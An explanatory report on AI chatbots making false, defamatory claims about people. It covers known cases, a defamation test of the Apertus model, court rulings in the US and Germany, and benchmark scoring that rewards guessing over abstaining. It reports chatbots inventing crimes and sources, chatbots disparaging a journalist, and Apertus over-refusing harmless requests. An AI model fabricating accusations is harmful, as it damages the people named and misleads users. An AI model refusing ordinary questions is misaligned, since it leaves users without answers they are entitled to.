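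The known cases show which kinds of error are possible, and that an error can recur after a company has apparently fixed it, as the one about Bernklau did. But they can't show whether false accusations appear in one answer in a hundred or one in a million. They also can't show that semi-public people suffer most, since Turley and MacIsaac were already well known when they were falsely accused.

### Exclusion that nobody notices

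Krueger and Osler, philosophers at the University of Exeter, argue that some of the harm is inherently invisible. They define gossip as one party telling another something about an absent third person that isn't common knowledge and usually involves that person breaking a norm. They accept that chatbots have no motives and no interest in anyone, but they say a chatbot's answer to a private question about somebody's character still fits this definition and can harm that person as other gossip does. An employer, landlord or lender hears something bad, quietly chooses someone else, and never explains why. Krueger and Osler call this a "soft" blacklist.

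Krueger and Osler's main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the New York Times. In 2023 Roose published an unsettling conversation with Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, and Microsoft then restricted what the chatbot could do. In the following months, friends and readers sent Roose screenshots of other companies' chatbots criticising him. Output from Google's Gemini suggested that a focus on sensationalism could overshadow his analysis, and a long rant from Meta's Llama 3 ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". Krueger and Osler suggest that an employer who consulted a chatbot might have had doubts about Roose if he hadn't written publicly about the problem.

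They fear this could happen, but they don't identify an employer who did so. Their other example of blacklisting involves two imaginary film stars whom a chatbot falsely accuses of having an affair. They do cite a real man who missed out on jobs and relationships because a search of his name revealed a prison term from his youth. But that information was true, he had written about it himself, and it came from an ordinary search engine.

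MacIsaac's case, which came after Krueger and Osler's paper, supplies some of the evidence the paper lacks. An organisation read a false AI-written summary of him and cancelled his concert because of it. He learned the reason only because the concert was already booked and the organisers told him. Had they read the summary a few months earlier, while choosing whom to invite, they could have picked another fiddler without his ever knowing. His case makes the hidden exclusion that Krueger and Osler describe plausible, but it doesn't show that such exclusion is common.

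Most of the other harm in these cases is either distress or something the person feared. MacIsaac said he was afraid for his safety when he went on stage a few days after learning of the summary. His fear was real, though nobody attacked him. He also said he could have been jailed at a border, according to infonews.ca, but that didn't happen. Hood called the answers about him "potentially really damaging", and Fortune (2023) reports that one of his lawyers argued that reputation is central to an elected official's role. Neither statement is evidence that voters turned against him. Bernklau had to hire a lawyer. Copilot was also giving directions to his home alongside a false claim that he had abused children, which put him at real risk even though nobody turned up.

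Krueger and Osler also worry about chatbots spreading claims to each other, as the output of one ends up in the training text of the next. They call this "feral" because no listener is there to object that a story sounds implausible. It could happen to someone like Roose, whose article drew a lot of commentary. It is much less likely to happen to the councillor through training, because a claim seems to have to appear dozens of times before a model can recall it. A chatbot is more likely to repeat the accusation against her the way one did with Turley, by searching the web, finding a page that discusses the accusation and treating that page as confirmation.

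### Testing models directly

A better way to estimate frequency is to ask a model about many people and check the answers. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models built by Swiss public institutions, did a small version of this before releasing Apertus 1.5. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe a manual test of what they call private person defamation, where a user looks up a real person and gets partly false, damaging information. It had two parts:

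- They used a two-step prompt designed to get the model to go along with a lawsuit that did not exist.
- They checked whether the model would write a biography accurate enough to identify a private person but wrong about that person's life.

They ran both parts in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They included Serbian, written in Cyrillic script, because it has much less training text.

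Results varied a lot between languages and names. The model refused to write a biography in the great majority of cases. When it did write one, it added a disclaimer or produced something a reader could not reasonably connect to a real person. It rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian. The developers judged that it did better than other commonly used open models and went ahead with the release.

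The lawsuit prompt resembles a leading question that might mislead a chatbot about the councillor, such as "Didn't she resign over missing money?" Encouragingly, a fairly small model nearly always rejected this kind of false premise in four languages. The Serbian result is less encouraging, though the weakness may not be specific to questions about people. In the same round of testing, the model consistently warned users about harmful health advice in every language but Serbian. Its safeguards seem weaker in Serbian generally, so someone whose neighbours ask questions in a smaller language may get less protection than a person in Zurich or London.

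Xu and colleagues give no counts, so "the vast majority" could mean 80% or 99%, a difference that matters a great deal to the people in the remainder. It is also unclear how much the refusals reflect caution about private people in particular. On a separate benchmark of requests that look harmful but often aren't, the smaller Apertus model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% early in post-training to 81.5% by the end, and the larger model's from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the developers treat only the trend as meaningful. But a model that refuses so readily may also turn down many harmless questions about people, including some it could have answered correctly.

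Apertus also differs from the chatbots most people use. Its developers filtered personal information out of the training text and used a training method that suppresses word-for-word memorisation, so it may contain less information about private people. The test also looked at what the model invents, so it would not catch Google's error about MacIsaac, which came from real web pages about someone else.

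Election candidates would be good subjects for a fuller audit. The ballot lists every candidate, including those hardly anyone has written about, so the sample wouldn't depend on who complained. Li and Shi used an official list of contest medallists for the same reason. ChatGPT's wrong pictures of candidates in Honieh Barzegari's district hint at what such an audit might find, but wrong pictures are not accusations, and one district isn't enough to establish a rate.

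An auditor counting false accusations would have to ask each chatbot both a neutral and a leading question, with web search on and off, and repeat them because answers change. The auditor would also have to separate false accusations from refusals and harmless mistakes, because a chatbot that invents a conviction in one answer out of fifty is a greater threat to a candidate than one that gets the candidate's former job wrong every time.

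The main difficulty is sample size. If an auditor checks 300 independent answers and finds no false accusations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because even at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance of seeing none. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 answers with no false accusations. Asking about the same 50 candidates 600 times each would not be a good substitute, because the person at risk may be a candidate outside the 50 who shares a name with a criminal.

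## What have courts decided about false statements by AI?

A person who discovers a false accusation can sue for defamation, which means communicating a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the best-known US cases against AI companies, judges have rejected one claim and let two others go ahead, but no judge or jury has awarded damages. In Germany, a court ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two publishers. The outcomes differ partly because a US claimant has to prove that the company was at least careless, while a German claimant who only wants the false statement stopped does not have to.

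### What a US claimant must prove

Defamation law varies by state, but a claimant generally has to prove four things:

- A false statement of fact: the statement must be about the claimant and damage the claimant's reputation. Opinions don't count, and neither do small mistakes in a statement that is true overall.
- Publication: somebody other than the claimant must have received the statement. One person is enough.
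- Fault: the company must have been negligent or worse.
- Harm: the claimant must have suffered some injury, such as a cancelled contract, lost standing in the community or emotional distress.

States differ on what harm a plaintiff must prove. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) explains that Delaware does not require proof of financial loss for certain kinds of accusation, which lawyers call defamation per se. Tennessee has no such category, but its courts accept emotional distress as harm.

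Publication is harder to prove against a chatbot than against a newspaper. Courts presume that somebody read an article in a circulating newspaper, but usually only one user sees a chatbot's answer. If the councillor asks a chatbot about herself and the answer contains an accusation, she still has no evidence that anyone else got the same answer. The company's records might show who did, but a claimant normally sees them only in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and many cases end before then.

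### Where do semi-public people fall?

How much fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not require spite. The Court later extended the rule to public figures. Both groups must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

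| Claimant | Who counts | Fault to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Public official | Elected officials, candidates, and government employees with substantial responsibility | Actual malice, for statements about their conduct or fitness for office |
| Public figure | People with general fame or influence | Actual malice |
| Limited-purpose public figure | People who have stepped into a particular public controversy | Actual malice, for statements connected with that controversy |
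| Private figure | Everyone else | Usually negligence |

A family doctor or the owner of a small shop is normally a private figure. A doctor who leads a campaign against closing a hospital may become a limited-purpose public figure, but only for statements connected with the campaign. If a chatbot invented a drink-driving conviction for the same doctor, the doctor would probably have to prove only negligence.

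The councillor holds elected office, so in the United States she would be a public official, like Sullivan, who was a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama. A claim that she left a charity over missing money bears on her fitness for office, so she would have to prove actual malice, as a senator would, even though only five web pages mention her.

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court gave two reasons for treating public officials and public figures differently from private people. They have usually accepted closer scrutiny, and they can usually answer a false statement through the media. The councillor accepted scrutiny when she stood for election. But she can't answer a statement she has never seen, and a reply in the local newspaper might not reach the one resident who read the statement.

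Private figures have less to prove about fault than public figures, but not necessarily about harm. If the statement concerns a public matter and they prove only negligence, they can recover only for the harm they can show. English law has no actual-malice rule and doesn't require claimants to prove fault, but they must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation.

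### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters is a nationally known radio host and gun-rights advocate. In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint on the web, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Walters of defrauding and embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Walters was not a party to that lawsuit and had never held a position at the foundation, according to Ballard Spahr (2024), another law firm. His lawyers' *Plaintiff’s Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* says that the answer presented him as the defendant in a case that did not exist.

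Walters sued in June 2023, and in January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the claim. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave several grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit partly because nobody in the position of the journalist who received ChatGPT's answer could reasonably have taken it as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). The judge found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes provides inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Walters also failed to show that the journalist believed the answer, according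 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). The journalist checked the claim and never published it.

The judge also ruled for OpenAI on fault. OpenAI had argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) that Walters was a nationally known public figure, and the judge agreed that he had to prove actual malice. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate, but he produced no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. The judge found no proof of negligence either, so Walters would have lost on fault even as a private figure. Finally, Walters had suffered no loss, since the only person who read the claim did not believe it.

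The law professor Eric Goldman considered the case "bogus" but thought the ruling had some value. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he notes that the court rejected automatic liability for every hallucination and implied that a company that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with actual malice. If other courts adopted the second point, a company that generally worked hard on accuracy could ignore a specific error even after someone had proved it.

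*Walters* is a weak guide to most other cases because its facts strongly favored OpenAI. The only reader was a journalist who could compare the answer with the real complaint. A resident who asks about the councillor has no such document to check, and might believe the answer and vote accordingly. The councillor could then overcome the argument that nobody believed the statement, and perhaps the argument that it caused no harm, but she would still have to prove fault.

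### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October that year. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says that all 22 are false and that the AI invented sources for them. Google has not argued that any of them is true.

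Much of the case depends on when Google knew. Starbuck alleges the following sequence:

1. In December 2023 he posted on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, about false statements from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. A Google employee emailed him the same day.
2. In February 2024 he posted again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had been unable to help him and had resigned.
3. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department.
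4. On 14 August the first of the 22 statements appeared.

Google asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, had not alleged facts showing actual malice, and had not described harm that Tennessee law recognises. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams rejected all three arguments. At this stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, and in Delaware the claim goes ahead if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. Adams stressed that she was not endorsing Starbuck's allegations.

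Starbuck's largest figure for publication came from the chatbot itself, which supposedly admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he couldn't call its AI a habitual liar and then rely on its word. The judge let the figure stand for now because the AI might track such things. She did the same with an alleged admission that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against him, saying the court would not disregard that theory before discovery, "sensational as that theory may be" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026).

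Both admissions are very weak evidence. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to other users' conversations or to its developers' intentions, so it probably made them up, just as it makes up other details when prompted for them. Without the admissions, Starbuck will need to show in some other way that people received the statements. He alleges that two people approached him in 2025 about things Google's AI had told them, but he has not named these people. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that their identities could become a problem.

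The letters to the legal department matter more. Neither side showed them to the court, so the judge did not know which statements they listed. She reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who then did nothing. Proving that would give Starbuck evidence of actual malice that Walters never had.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*, without success. Adams observed that the Georgia court had ruled only after discovery, with the warnings and their circumstances in evidence. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as damaging. That would help someone like the councillor, who might find a resident willing to say they had seen the statement but not that they had believed it.

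### Keene v. Google

James Keene went to prison on drug charges and later helped the FBI by befriending Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in another prison. Apple TV dramatised the story as *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overview described him as serving life without parole and cited Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. A later answer allegedly added that the sentence was for murdering three women. Hall is serving a life sentence, so Google's AI seems to have given Keene the wrong role in a true story, as ChatGPT did with the whistleblower Brian Hood.

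In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let part of Keene's claim go ahead. He treated Keene as a limited-purpose public figure who must prove actual malice. Google had argued that its AI Overviews were starting points for research and carried a warning that AI "may include mistakes". The judge found that the parties disputed whether the warning had appeared, which he could not settle on a motion to dismiss.

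Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, adding statements that he dates to June through September 2026. One allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and another a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He denies that he ever sold guns or was a kingpin. He may find it harder to win on these statements than on the one about a life sentence, because they exaggerate a real criminal record and a court could find some of them close enough to the truth.

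Keene's allegations about notice, however, are more specific than Starbuck's. He says that he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error in its AI. An apology would show that somebody at Google had read and accepted his complaint, which Starbuck still has to establish. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October, and none of these allegations has reached trial. The sum he wants is also unclear, because one page of the complaint asks for at least $2.5 million and another for "$250.000.000".

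### Namesakes, lost contracts and a settlement

Other US cases have produced little law so far. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because Bing's AI summary had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty in a terrorism case. In October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration, and no court ruled on whether merging two people is defamation. The case would have been a useful test for people with few web mentions, because each half of the summary was roughly true of somebody.

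Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, alleges that customers cancelled contracts because Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If a court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will have to prove only negligence, and the cancelled contracts would be much better evidence of harm than Walters had. The case has not reached that point. A federal court sent it back to the Minnesota state courts because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a collection of posts by the law professor Eugene Volokh.

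Before suing Google, Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over similar statements by its AI. They settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on AI bias. A settlement sets no precedent, and an obscure claimant has no comparable service to offer a company in return for settling.

By mid-2026 Volokh had counted only nine claims in US courts over false statements by AI. The two latest allege that an AI mischaracterised real events instead of inventing events.

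### German rulings on AI answers

The two publishers in the Munich case were the company behind the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. On 20 and 26 January 2026, somebody searched for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete offered to users. The AI Overviews began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name. They also linked the publishers to unrelated firms. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about one of those firms, and it did not mention the publishers.

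The publishers' lawyer emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview later changed on its own, and a newer version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm.

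On 28 May 2026 the regional court, LG München I (2026), issued a preliminary injunction that forbade Google to repeat most of the claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers had not asked for damages in this case. The court gave several reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements:

- The AI had evaluated the search results, arranged them under its own headings and added advice on what to do. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's view of the opening "Yes" as going "beyond the mere presentation of links".
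- Some of the claims appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them, so checking is feasible.
- People need search engines to find their way around the web, but they can manage without AI summaries. German courts had given search engines lenient treatment partly because the web would be unusable without them.

The court also worried that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because none of the linked sites had made the false connection. The court reporter Martin Bernklau was in the same position.

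This reasoning fits invention and conflation better than repetition. The councillor's resignation appears on a linked page, so Google could argue that its overview only reports what the newspaper wrote. But some of the Munich claims, such as the one about charging customers who had already paid, may have come from customer reviews. The court held Google responsible for those too, because the AI had reworded them as its own claims and Google could not show that they were true. In Germany, whoever makes a damaging factual claim generally has to show that it is true, while in the United States the person suing usually has to show that it is false.

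A Berlin court reached a different result four days later. LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark and competition claims over AI answers that recommended cheaper imitations of its scents. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the two rulings are compatible because the Berlin answers largely repeated the ordinary search results, with a link for each statement, while the Munich answers went well beyond their sources. If that difference determines liability, Google could avoid liability for an answer that faithfully repeats one wrong article. But the Berlin case concerned trademarks, so it may be of little help in cases about reputation.

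In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability and lists three more rulings. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected a medical association's claim against Google but accepted that a false overview could break competition law. That month, a Hamburg court ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from claiming that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. In May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm held a company responsible under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The rulings agree less than Vetrugno suggests, because the courts applied different laws and the claimant in Frankfurt lost.

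According to Security Management, Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling and that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate. Even if that is true, it is no defence to a claim about an inaccurate overview. The Munich and Hamburg claimants were organisations. An individual such as the councillor could rely on the same right to protect her reputation, and also on data-protection law, which companies can't use.

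### Do warnings defeat a claim?

AI companies often argue that nobody can reasonably take a chatbot's answer as fact when it comes with a warning. Google argued in *Keene* that, because its overviews carry disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe they conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). If courts accepted this argument, a company could avoid liability for every answer by attaching the same disclaimer to all of them.

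*Walters* gives Google's argument about warnings less support than it seems to. The journalist in that case received repeated warnings during the conversation, was familiar with the real lawsuit and quickly found out that the answer was wrong. A small line under an AI Overview is much less informative, and the judges in *Starbuck* and *Keene* would not give the argument any weight without evidence of what users had seen. Neither judge has ruled that warnings are irrelevant, so Google can raise the argument again.

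In Munich, Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that people who make a statement are not normally excused because others could check it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the headline. The judges added that an AI Overview would be far less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and check each link, which is hard to reconcile with how Google promotes it.

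Volokh takes a similar view of US law, arguing that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. Someone who says "I can't vouch for this, but I hear she stole from the charity" can still ruin a reputation. This seems right for a general warning, which gives the resident no more reason to doubt the resignation than the councillor's party. A specific warning, such as a note that only one newspaper reported the resignation, would be a better defence because it changes what the answer claims. None of these courts had measured how warnings affect what readers believe.

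### Does a complaint create fault?

Actual malice requires a kind of knowledge or intention that a model does not have, so US courts look for a person at the company who knew the statement was false. Usually nobody there knows until someone complains. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the answer about Walters before ChatGPT produced it, and he had not asked for a correction before suing.

Volokh argued in a 2023 law-review article that once a complaint alerts a company that its model is making a specific false claim about someone, the company knows the claim is probably false. If it could block the claim and takes no reasonable steps to do so, it is at least reckless about later answers. He would also let private figures sue for negligence over answers given before any complaint, if they can prove actual loss. The first argument, which relies on an ordinary rule of defamation law, is more persuasive.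 Goldman's point about *Walters* counts against the second. If courts ask whether a company met industry standards, they first have to decide what the industry and its standards are, which can be expensive enough to turn lawsuits into a weapon.

The companies dispute even the narrower argument. Google told the Delaware court that Starbuck had not described the contents of his letters, and that he should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. In Munich, it argued that the complaint did not make the violation obvious, and that the text had since disappeared. The Munich judges left open whether a duty to check arises only after a complaint, because Google had received one and still had not compared its overview with the sources. They also held that the disappearance proved little, because the same claims could come back, as the ones about Bernklau did.

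Some complaints may also be false. A company that blocks every statement people object to would help a councillor who really had taken the charity's money. A rule based on notice works only if the complaint includes evidence, such as a letter from the charity, and somebody reads it.

Another difficulty is that a model's answers vary. Keene complained about a false claim of a life sentence and later objected to the word "kingpin". US courts haven't settled whether a complaint about one falsehood puts a company on notice of later ones. If it doesn't, a person could spend years reporting new versions of the same error.

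Even a successful rule of this kind would leave much of the harm uncompensated. Suppose a resident gets the false answer about the councillor in February, the councillor finds out and writes to the company in March, and a second resident gets the same answer in April. As a public official, the councillor would probably have no claim over the February answer, because it came before the company had notice. To claim over the April answer, she would have to find the second resident.

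### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a person defamed in a Facebook comment generally can't sue Facebook. But the protection does not cover information the service itself helped to create, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

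Courts have had little occasion to test this. *Walters* was decided on other grounds, and none of Google's three arguments for dismissing *Starbuck* involved Section 230. For that motion, Google assumed that an AI's output can be defamatory. The nearest ruling is in *Bouck*, a case about social media advertisements, where a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling is preliminary, does not bind other courts and may never be upheld on appeal.

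The strength of the immunity argument probably depends on where the false statement came from. If a chatbot invents a bankruptcy for the councillor, no one else provided that information. If it attributes a namesake's fraud conviction to her, someone else provided the court report, but the chatbot connected it to her. If it misreads an accurate article about her vote, the newspaper provided the opposite of what the chatbot wrote. Section 230 seems like a poor fit in all three cases.

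The company has a much better argument when its chatbot repeats a published claim. The newspaper published the claim that she resigned over missing money, and quoting the article with a link is close to what a search engine does. Even without immunity, relying on an ordinary local newspaper is hard to call reckless, at least until she sends proof that the story is wrong. She could sue the newspaper instead, but most US states allow only one to three years for that, and a chatbot can repeat a much older article.

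## Does it help if the model declines to answer?

If the chatbot had replied "I don't know", there would have been no false statement to sue over. Researchers call this abstention, which covers both declining to answer and admitting to not knowing the answer. It can stop a chatbot from inventing a bankruptcy for the councillor. It helps much less with the newspaper's mistake, and the usual way of testing models discourages it.

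### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students sitting an exam. Most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that guesses the councillor's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" gets nothing. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess might be right.

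If two models have learned the same facts, but one abstains when its confidence is low and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on a test that gives no credit for abstaining. A developer who chooses between them by score will then release the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with invented details.

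Right-or-wrong scoring also gives a model no credit for asking for clarification. If two women share the councillor's name, "Which county do you mean?" is probably the best reply, but it would count as a failure.

None of the ten benchmarks is about people, and several test mathematics, science or programming, so they would affect biographies only if the habit of guessing carried over from other subjects. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues argue for it without an experiment that isolates the effect of scoring.

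### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t. An error loses one point at a threshold of 0.5 and nine points at 0.9. At 0.9, a random guess at the councillor's birthday would lose almost nine points on average. At a threshold of zero, errors carry no penalty, which is how most benchmarks work now.

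Some school exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. AI researchers have done so too, but mostly in separate hallucination tests, and a developer can do badly on those and still top the main leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold for answering openly, because without it a model has no indication of how cautious to be.

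Kalai and colleagues also published results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on general topics. The last two columns show each model's score on 100 questions under the two ways of scoring.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score if errors are free | Score if errors cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −651 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −212 |

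When errors carry no penalty, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. When each error loses nine points, o4-mini scores far lower, and a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of zero. GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong in more than half of the answers it gave, so it had learned to decline often, but not whenever it was likely to be wrong. Neither model had been told about the nine-point penalty.

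At least one public leaderboard now penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. In the first results, published that November (Artificial Analysis, 2025), the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic's models did well by guessing less often, and OpenAI's and xAI's by answering more questions correctly. On a 2026 version of the leaderboard, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that 17% of all Grok's answers were false.

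### What threshold would an accusation justify?

Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty for an error would ideally reflect the harm it does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and its users. A rough judgement of harm can still be used to set a confidence threshold. If a false answer does L times as much harm as a true one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above L/(L + 1).

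| Harm of a false answer, relative to the benefit of a true one | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |
| 999 times | 99.9% |

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treating that as a ratio of harms gives a confidence threshold of about 91%. That seems too low for a chatbot, because a defendant in court has a lawyer, a hearing and a right of appeal, while the councillor doesn't know the conversation took place. A chatbot that accused people at exactly 91% confidence would be wrong about one in eleven of them. For an accusation of crime, 99% seems like a minimum, though that is a judgement about how much a reputation is worth.

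Setting a high confidence threshold for answering works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 99%, a 99% threshold will allow ten times as many false accusations as intended. Post-training tends to make the model's confidence less accurate.

The threshold also has to apply to each claim separately. A chatbot might assign 99.9% confidence to the councillor's party and 40% to a claim that she went bankrupt. With one threshold for the whole reply, it would have to either include the bankruptcy or leave out the party. Kalai and colleagues attach one threshold to each question, which suits a question about a single fact, such as "When was she born?", better than "Who is she?", which calls for several.

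### Training a model to say less

In the simplest training method, often called refusal tuning, the developer asks the model questions with known answers, then trains it to answer the ones it got right and to say "I don't know" to the rest. This can work on new names if training links refusal to the familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found. But a biography usually mixes correct and incorrect claims, so judging each answer as simply right or wrong is too crude for most descriptions of people.

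Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, worked claim by claim instead:

1. A model wrote several responses to each prompt.
2. A second model, which the researchers had trained as a fact-checker, compared every claim with documents from a search engine, Wikipedia and a database of facts.
3. For each claim that failed the check, they asked the first model whether the claim was factual, without showing it any documents. If it answered "unknown", they had it delete the claim. Otherwise, it had to correct the claim.
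4. They scored the original and revised responses by the percentage of claims that were true, and trained the first model to prefer the high scorers.

They deleted unfamiliar claims because earlier research found that training a model to state unfamiliar facts can make it hallucinate more. Such training makes the model worse at separating facts it has learned from claims that merely sound plausible. So fine-tuning a model on the councillor's five pages might make it less reliable about other people.

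On a biography-writing test, the method raised the share of true claims by about 17% for one small Llama model and 14% for another. The trained model also wrote less about unfamiliar subjects and more about popular ones. GPT-5 barely varied its length this way in Braslavski and colleagues' tests. A shorter description of the councillor would leave less room for invented details, even if the chatbot never refused to answer.

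Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to decline. In this method, the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, for the same reason that exams do. If the model instead loses points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know", training can encourage it to decline. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests could serve as such a reward.

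### What developers report about people

PersonQA is OpenAI's test for questions about people. The answer to each question is a publicly available fact, according to the blog post *OpenAI's New o3 and o4-mini Models Show Mixed Results on Hallucination Tests* (alby13, 2025). Anand, writing for the software vendor AIMon, collected these results from OpenAI's own model reports. The last column is an estimate because the collected figures include no abstention rate.

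| Model | Date of report | Right | Hallucination rate | Declined (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3–4% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16–31% |

The range for o4-mini is wide because its hallucination rate could be interpreted in two ways. If the rate is the share of all questions that the model got wrong, o4-mini declined to answer 16% of them. If it is the share of attempted answers that were wrong, as alby13's description suggests, o4-mini declined about 31% of questions and gave false answers to only about a third.

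PersonQA would also be an easy test for a case like the councillor's, because every question in it has a public answer. Nobody has published her birthday, so the only right reply to a question about it is "I don't know".

These figures are well over a year old, and some of OpenAI's more recent reports use other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers ordinary factual conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) used only conversations flagged by users, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The hallucination sections of these two reports don't include separate results for questions about people or abstention rates, so a reader can't tell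 whether the newer models answer more questions correctly or decline more often.

Flagged conversations are also a poor sample of the errors that hurt semi-public people. Users can flag an error only if they notice it, and a resident who reads that the councillor went bankrupt has no particular reason to doubt it.

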